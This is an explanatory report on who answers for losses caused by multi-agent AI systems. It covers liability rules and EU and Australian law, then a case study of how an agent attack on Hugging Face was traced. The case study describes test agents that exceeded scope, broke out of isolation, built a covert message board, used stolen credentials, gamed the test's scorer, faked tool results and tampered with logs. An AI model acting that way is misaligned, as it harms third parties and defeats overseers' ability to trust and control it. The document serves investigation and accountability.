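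### From a cause to a party that must answer

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain itself, and a forum, which judges the actor and may impose consequences. For the lost payment, the actor might be the data firm, and the forum might be a court, an arbitrator or the company, which can cancel the contract.

Cranefield and Oren take three purposes of accountability from Bovens's work on governments: controlling those in office, preventing concentrations of power, and making organisations learn. They consider control and learning the relevant ones for systems of agents. These two don't always go together, since the data firm could refund €4,200 the same afternoon without changing its researcher.

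In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the main difficulty "the problem of many hands." When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one whose part was large enough to deserve the blame. Here, each party has an excuse with some merit. The data firm can say that three reviewers were there to catch its mistakes. The software firm can say that its reviewers relied on the number they received. The company can say that it rented both services so that its staff wouldn't have to check.

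Bovens describes four ways of dealing with the problem of many hands. The organisation can answer as a whole, the person at the top can answer for everyone, every member can answer for the whole, or each can answer for their own part. Inside one company, the head of accounts can answer for everyone. Three separate companies have nobody above them all, so the law or a contract has to specify who answers.

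### Four rules for one lost payment

One option is for a court to look for the party that breached a duty and make it pay for the loss the breach caused. This is fair, and it gives the firm that can fix the problem a reason to do so. If the researcher misread a clear invoice, for example, the data firm pays the €4,200 and has a reason to improve its agent.

The rule depends on evidence that is often poor. The best published method finds the decisive step in only about half of the natural failures on Who&When, and trained readers often disagree about the same log. If an outsider planted the account number in the invoice, the two firms can also argue about whether the researcher should have noticed. Experts could easily charge more than €4,200 to settle that. A company that has to prove its case may well give up and bear the loss, even if the data firm was careless.

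Another option is to hold the deployer, the business that uses the agents in its own work, liable whatever the trace shows. Many legal systems similarly make employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employer was not careless. In the payment example, the deployer is the paying company. The rule would help the supplier, which could demand its €4,200 from the company without knowing that the researcher exists. The company also chose the agents, decided that two votes were enough, and can buy insurance.

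The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers can already pass liability on to deployers far too freely, though deployers often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent the harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent it. If the deployer alone were liable, the data firm might lose some customers for supplying wrong numbers, but nothing else. The company could try to negotiate a right to compensation, but a small customer of a large data firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

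A third rule makes the parties jointly and severally liable. The injured party can claim the whole loss from any of them, and the one that pays can then reclaim the others' shares. No formula dictates those shares, but the Shapley values calculated earlier for three approvals would divide the loss like this:

| Party | Agents | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data firm | researcher | 7/20 | €1,470 |
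| Software firm | three reviewers | 3/10 | €1,260 |
| Company | buyer | 7/20 | €1,470 |

The company would bear its own €1,470 and could claim the remaining €2,730 from either firm. If it collected everything from the data firm and the software firm then went bankrupt, the data firm would also bear the software firm's €1,260. If each firm owed only its own share, the company would lose that €1,260 instead.

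Joint liability protects the victim when one of the liable firms can't pay. Some legal systems also apply it when one of two parties must have caused the harm but nobody can tell which, as is common when agents' logs contradict each other. But a careful firm may have to pay for a careless one that has no money. The firms also still have to argue about causes later, when they divide the damages among themselves, and a different causal model could give them different shares.

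Cranefield and Oren take a different approach from all of these and propose agents that can themselves give an account of their conduct. Such an agent would decide in advance what information to preserve, explain itself when asked, point out mitigating circumstances, and accept new instructions as a result. After the lost payment, the researcher might explain that it took the number from an emailed invoice and had no access to older ones. The company could then give it access to the older invoices and tell it to compare the numbers.

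That would be useful for learning but would not bring the money back. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy that the public expects after a failure: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and making sure it doesn't happen again. An agent could help correct the error and prevent a repeat, but compensation has to come from somebody with assets.

The agent's explanation is also weak evidence. Cranefield and Oren cite a distinction between an account as a financial record, which an auditor checks against fixed standards, and an account as a story someone tells to justify what they did. An agent's explanation is closer to the story. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that such an explanation is worth very little in a dispute, however confident it sounds, and that businesses need a separate record of who authorised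 what and within which limits. Working across companies adds another problem, because the data firm controls the researcher's instructions and could tell it not to discuss its sources.

Holding agents to account might also change their behaviour in unwanted ways. In studies, people who expect to justify themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology and think that agents designed to reason rationally about accountability would avoid it. This seems too optimistic, because if the software firm penalises a reviewer for every wrong approval but never for a wrong refusal, a rational reviewer will refuse everything.

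The four rules can, and probably should, be combined. The company could pay the supplier at once, then recover the money from the two firms according to fault. Where the evidence doesn't separate their fault, the firms would be jointly liable. The agents' explanations would help the engineers with repairs.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*,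 the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the logging duties.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Logging for stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Revised product liability rules | 9 December 2026 | unchanged |

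An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses, summarised in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and justice. Even for agents on the list, the logging duties don't require companies to use a common identifier for a task, so three companies could each keep a lawful log and still be unable to connect the logs.

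The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it covers only damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes. This includes injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not include the €4,200 stolen from a company, so the three companies would have to rely on their contracts and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

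A homeowner could use the new rules if agents from several firms ran the heating and a defect in one of them let the pipes freeze and burst. As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, the homeowner still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

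- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the homeowner needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so EU law has adopted the third rule for this kind of case.

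Australia is at an earlier stage. Both Houses of its parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) report in *From patchwork to playbook*. Its final report followed on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22, in Neely's summary, is that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. It isn't binding. It would stop the company from blaming the loss on its software, but as summarised it doesn't settle how three companies should share one loss.

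### What a missing record costs

The party that could have kept a record is often the one it would incriminate. A presumption changes that party's incentives. Suppose customers bring ten disputes of €4,200 each against the data firm in one year, and the firm was at fault in four of them. Suppose also that a proper record always shows who was at fault and that customers can obtain it. The firm would then pay the following in total.

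| | Customers must prove fault | Court presumes fault if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the record | €16,800 | €16,800 |
| Firm keeps no record | €0 | €42,000 |

If customers must prove fault, keeping no record saves the firm €16,800. With the presumption, keeping one saves it €25,200, because the firm can show that it did nothing wrong in six of the disputes. A firm that is at fault every time would gain nothing from keeping records, but it could no longer avoid liability by having none. The firm must also be unable to edit the record afterwards, or a dishonest firm would falsify it.

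The EU directive achieves this only in part. Its disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a firm that kept no logs has none to disclose. Under one of the directive's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, a product is presumed defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the AI Act won't require logging for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, a claimant facing a firm with no logs will often have to rely on the directive's provision for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

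Timing can also undermine the rule, because a firm could lawfully delete a log long before anyone asks for it. A homeowner generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. Neither law makes clear whether a court would hold the deletion against the firm.

The three companies in the payment example don't have to wait for legislation. They could agree by contract that each will keep its part of the record of every transaction for three years and hand it over within, say, ten days of a dispute. A company that failed to do so would bear the loss unless it could show that it was not at fault.

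### When no company holds the whole record

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, but none can control the whole system. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

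If the company owned all five agents, it could order its staff to hand over every log. With three owners, it can show from its own files that the wrong number came from the data firm. It can't show whether the researcher misread a genuine invoice or correctly copied a forged one, because the data firm has the invoice. Knowing which firm the error came from may be enough to send a bill, but deciding what to repair requires knowing the cause.

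Reid and colleagues trace new failures under federated governance to misaligned incentives, which are an obvious risk when companies handle evidence. Once the money has gone, each company wants to see the others' logs but has reasons to withhold its own. The companies therefore have to agree on shared task identifiers, access to records and a neutral investigator before anything goes wrong, when none of them knows who will be at fault.

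In an open environment there may be no agreement. If the researcher had taken the number from a stranger's agent on the internet, the company would have no right to that agent's logs and might not know who runs it. Reid and colleagues describe gaps that neither a single organisation nor a voluntary group can close, and leave the choice of policy to governments. Until governments act, the loss will mostly fall on whoever let their agent deal with the stranger's, much as it would under deployer liability, because victims can at least find that party.

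### Small operators and paper compliance

Heavy record-keeping burdens small firms more than large ones. The measurements of hash chains and receipts showed that writing log entries adds little overhead, but storing them securely, protecting the personal data in them and paying someone to read them is expensive. A two-person firm that supplies one agent might be blameless, lose part of its log in a server failure, and then have to pay because the missing entries created a presumption against it. If larger customers come to expect such losses, they may avoid small suppliers.

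EU legislators accepted part of this argument. In the 2026 regulation, they acknowledged that the AI Act had been more burdensome than expected, though they blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, not the logging duties. They extended simpler documentation, proportionate quality management and reduced penalties to companies somewhat larger than the small firms that already had them. A small provider of a high-risk system will still need logs, and White & Case point out that many of the substantive requirements stay the same.

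Neely would decide how much of a record to keep by what the agent does. An agent that drafts summaries or books meetings needs only a chat log, and anything more would be "governance theatre". Once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, it needs a proper record. This seems a better test than the size of the firm, since a small firm's agent can send a large payment to the wrong account. Borderline cases would still need some care, because booking a meeting is harmless but booking a non-refundable venue commits the business.

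Logging can also become a formality at firms that can easily afford it. Each reviewer could write "account number checked: yes" for every payment without checking, and an auditor would still find a complete file. *SARC*, the framework that turns regulations into automatic checks, concedes that if its rules miss a class of harmful actions, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification". A firm might also overwhelm a claimant with millions of log entries, but under the EU directive courts can require a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form.

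A limit that software enforces is harder to reduce to a formality. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could refund up to $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system stopped a $40 request before any money moved, regardless of the model's output. In the payment example, a similar rule could stop any transfer to an account that isn't on the company's supplier list. A short log entry would be enough to show that the rule had run, and a small company could probably afford both the rule and the logging.

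## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was traced to its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test problems, to measure how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep each agent isolated from the others and from the internet, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI had these agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had the traces they had left on its servers, but for a week after the attack neither company knew that the other had the rest of the evidence.

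Hugging Face used language-model agents to sort through the events it had recorded, about 17,600 in the fuller timeline it published on 27 July. From these records it could put the events in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It could also tell that an autonomous system had worked from many short-lived sandboxes, apparently using software built for security research. But it could not tell which model the attacking agents ran on, or even whether a company hosted the model or the attacker ran it privately.

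### Three matches between two inquiries

The dates below come mostly from the technical report on the incident by OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
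| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity by test agents in its research systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

On 19 July, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI examined files from an account its agents had been using to store material at a third company, which it calls Organization 1. It found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that the company could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates OpenAI's realisation to this reply. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI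 server.

The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because two attackers can find the same leaked password. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, and the storage account pointed to the particular agents OpenAI was investigating. OpenAI had made contact to limit the damage and learned by accident that its own agents were the attackers. Searching vendors' logs for planted text might have revealed the connection sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

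### From a message to the agent that wrote it

Even once the company was known, it was still unclear which agents had done what. The main source on this is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

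The agents communicated through Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used, by creating folders and writing messages in the folders' names. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Folder names have to be short, so the agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and the copy of the board that METR received had about 1.2 million entries. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' written reasoning.

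The agents chose their own names on the board, so a message's signature line was weak evidence of who wrote it. An investigator can instead find the author by matching a folder's name with the command that created the folder, which appears in a transcript.

To see how often this worked, METR drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action behind each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages, only the likely agent for six, and neither for one. Most of the six dated from after the likely agent's transcript broke off, or from a period that a restart had erased.

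METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages and that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on 93% is about five points either way.

An earlier version of this check had exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR took 15 messages about the attack and traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, and OpenAI's own larger test suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then searched all ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The first 285 transcripts gave no sign that most of the activity was missing, and METR discovered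 this only because it had a second record to compare them with.

The sample doesn't include messages agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this part of Artifactory held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. METR found moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the known times cluster together, and an estimate can be hours off where known times are sparse.

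The agents' reasoning can be better evidence of who influenced whom than the timing of their actions. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox on the board where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, a second agent did the same, but its reasoning described the idea as a new convention, so METR believes this agent invented the mailbox independently. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox and reasoned that it would use this new convention, which shows that it copied the idea.

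### Model, instance, coordinator and company

| Level | Answer | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | A few may have run on other models |
| Instance | About 700 agents, with many steps traced to a particular one | Some activity is missing |
| Coordinator | Several; one gave about a tenth of all assignments on the board | That one was not a main organiser of the attack |
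| Company | OpenAI | It did not ask for the attack |

The percentages for the models are shares of agents and don't measure damage. According to OpenAI, the internal model was behind the main chain of events, but one GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows from private datasets.

METR could name the individual agent instances behind the key steps. One that called itself 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on those servers.

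Both agents clearly contributed, but they might fail the but-for test. Hundreds of agents were sharing discoveries, so a few hours later another might have found a way in. An investigator could test this by replaying the run without 38148c's discovery, but OpenAI had shut down the internal model and restricted access to it, so METR couldn't query it. Even with the model, replaying more than a thousand agents that react to one another would have taken a huge amount of work. The causal claims about individual agents therefore rest on reading the transcripts.

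The most prominent coordinator was an agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big], with part of the name removed. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had at some point received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

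Most of that work was for other projects, which aimed to fool the program that scored the test. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, but JAN183411 and an agent called LILY did more to organise it. Most agents did not need an order to join. METR had an AI classifier list the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The classifier listed a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for only 25 of them, and wanting access to the scoring program or information about it for 97.

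At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and the attack slackened. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important organisers had stopped. The effect of losing them can't be isolated, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for.

The attack is easiest to trace at the company level, since OpenAI chose the test and launched the agents. OpenAI's instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target program, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The agents therefore exceeded their authority.

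OpenAI's choice of test may also have been a cause. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An investigator who models only the agents' actions would miss this possible cause.

The transcripts also let investigators study the agents' purpose. Hugging Face could see how the agents behaved from the outside. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and acted somewhat cautiously. Fortune wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also writes that they tried to steal solutions. METR, however, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring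 program worked. Its classifier labeled this the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts the main motive for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. But Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished them from its logs, because a dataset download looks the same in a log whatever the agent wanted from it.

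### What weakened the evidence

**Shared credentials.** OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them on the board for all the others. A log entry under one of those accounts would point to a user who had done nothing, though any of hundreds of agents could have produced it. One agent chose one stolen credential over others because its account looked well established and seemed more likely to gain access to a dataset.

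OpenAI had a similar problem with its own package store. Many research runs shared one login by design until OpenAI removed that login from new runs on 5 and 6 July. METR still had to identify authors through the transcripts, which suggests that the store's records did not distinguish between the agents.

The agents chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. It became confident that this was usually the case only after it had nearly all the transcripts.

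Restarts returned agents to an earlier state and erased the latest part of their transcripts, but their messages stayed on the board. METR estimates that the transcripts are missing 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent saw messages it had sent but did not remember sending, so asking it to explain them would have achieved little.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of systems that ran the package store, so the agents could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR found attempts to do so, but no successes, in the transcripts it had, which included none from 19 July. A tamper-evident log with checkpoints stored elsewhere would have provided firmer evidence of whether messages had been changed or deleted.

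In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the recorded result of at least one tool call. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it acknowledges that a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false results. OpenAI may have meant other logs, or it may count a log as unaffected if it accurately records a false result.

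METR's team couldn't read so much text in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one failed to state plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description.

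GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the analysts were instances of the same model as some of the agents they were investigating. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a search by these analysts. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful check, and Hugging Face had already shown that an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could analyse attack logs.

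### Whether the agents checked one another's identity

For most of the attack, agents had no reliable way to check who had written a message. At about 07:00 on 13 July, one agent announced that it had accidentally posted in another's name and triggered an unwanted action. A different agent worried that somebody might be impersonating others on purpose.

Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key and a signed message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages, fewer than 1% of all messages on the board. METR believes that CDA23 introduced signatures largely so that agents could prove who was telling them to start, stop or wait during shared work.

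No trusted authority had certified the keys, so an impostor could have passed as someone else by being the first to post a key under that name. Agents also didn't always check the signatures. One agent verified three signed messages and reported this on the board, but another saw that a message was signed and acted on it, apparently without verifying the signature.

The signatures came too late to help trace the break-in of 11 July, but they could add some evidence about later messages. An investigator who found a private key in one agent's transcript could link everything signed with that key to that agent, unless the agent had shared it.

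### Which safeguards would have helped

Most identity systems for agents would have made little difference, because they protect the channels that agents are supposed to use. SAGA's contact policies and A2A's signed cards matter only when one agent looks up another in the intended way. In this test, the agents weren't supposed to contact one another, and leaving a note in a package store doesn't require a token or a card. A record of delegation would have connected every agent with OpenAI, but it would have missed the assignments the agents gave one another, because those assignments carried no authority.

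Giving each agent a separate login to the package store would have been much more useful. The store could then have recorded which agent created each folder, regardless of the name in the message, and METR could have looked up most authors directly. OpenAI could also have noticed during the attack that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were writing to the same place. Separate logins would not have required the agents' cooperation, although they would have become less reliable once the agents obtained administrator access on 13 July.

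Some agents edited log files inside their own containers, but the edits had no effect because METR worked from transcripts that a different mechanism had recorded out of the agents' reach. Neither this separation nor a hash chain could guard against tool results that were already false when they entered the transcript. A separate record of the processes that actually ran, like the outside log that Dai and colleagues compared with the host's log, would have had a better chance of exposing false results.

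Signed receipts from Hugging Face could have warned the owners of the leaked credentials that somebody was using their accounts. The receipts would have identified the accounts but not the agents using them.

The agents also left most of their messages unencrypted, which helped the investigators. METR identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489 of them. Only 28 of the decoded files were in a format used for encrypted data. If the agents had encrypted everything end to end, the board would have shown little more than the messages' times and sizes. The transcripts would probably still have contained the text, since each agent had to write a message before encrypting it.

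### Disputes over the scope of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This period is reasonable for explaining that attack, but it leaves out a good deal of related activity. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

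The attribution depends on the period it covers. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. The count of two models is therefore correct for the attack on Hugging Face but not for the whole episode. Anyone attributing the later intrusion would also have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the agents that left the key material.

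METR had earlier published a broader list of questions for such investigations. The agreed scope of this one excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. METR can therefore say much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI should have done, though the latter matters more for holding the company accountable.

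On 3 August, METR proposed collecting a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if METR could state the limitations. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. After METR reported that most of the relevant activity was probably missing from the data it had, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied the broader set.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings.
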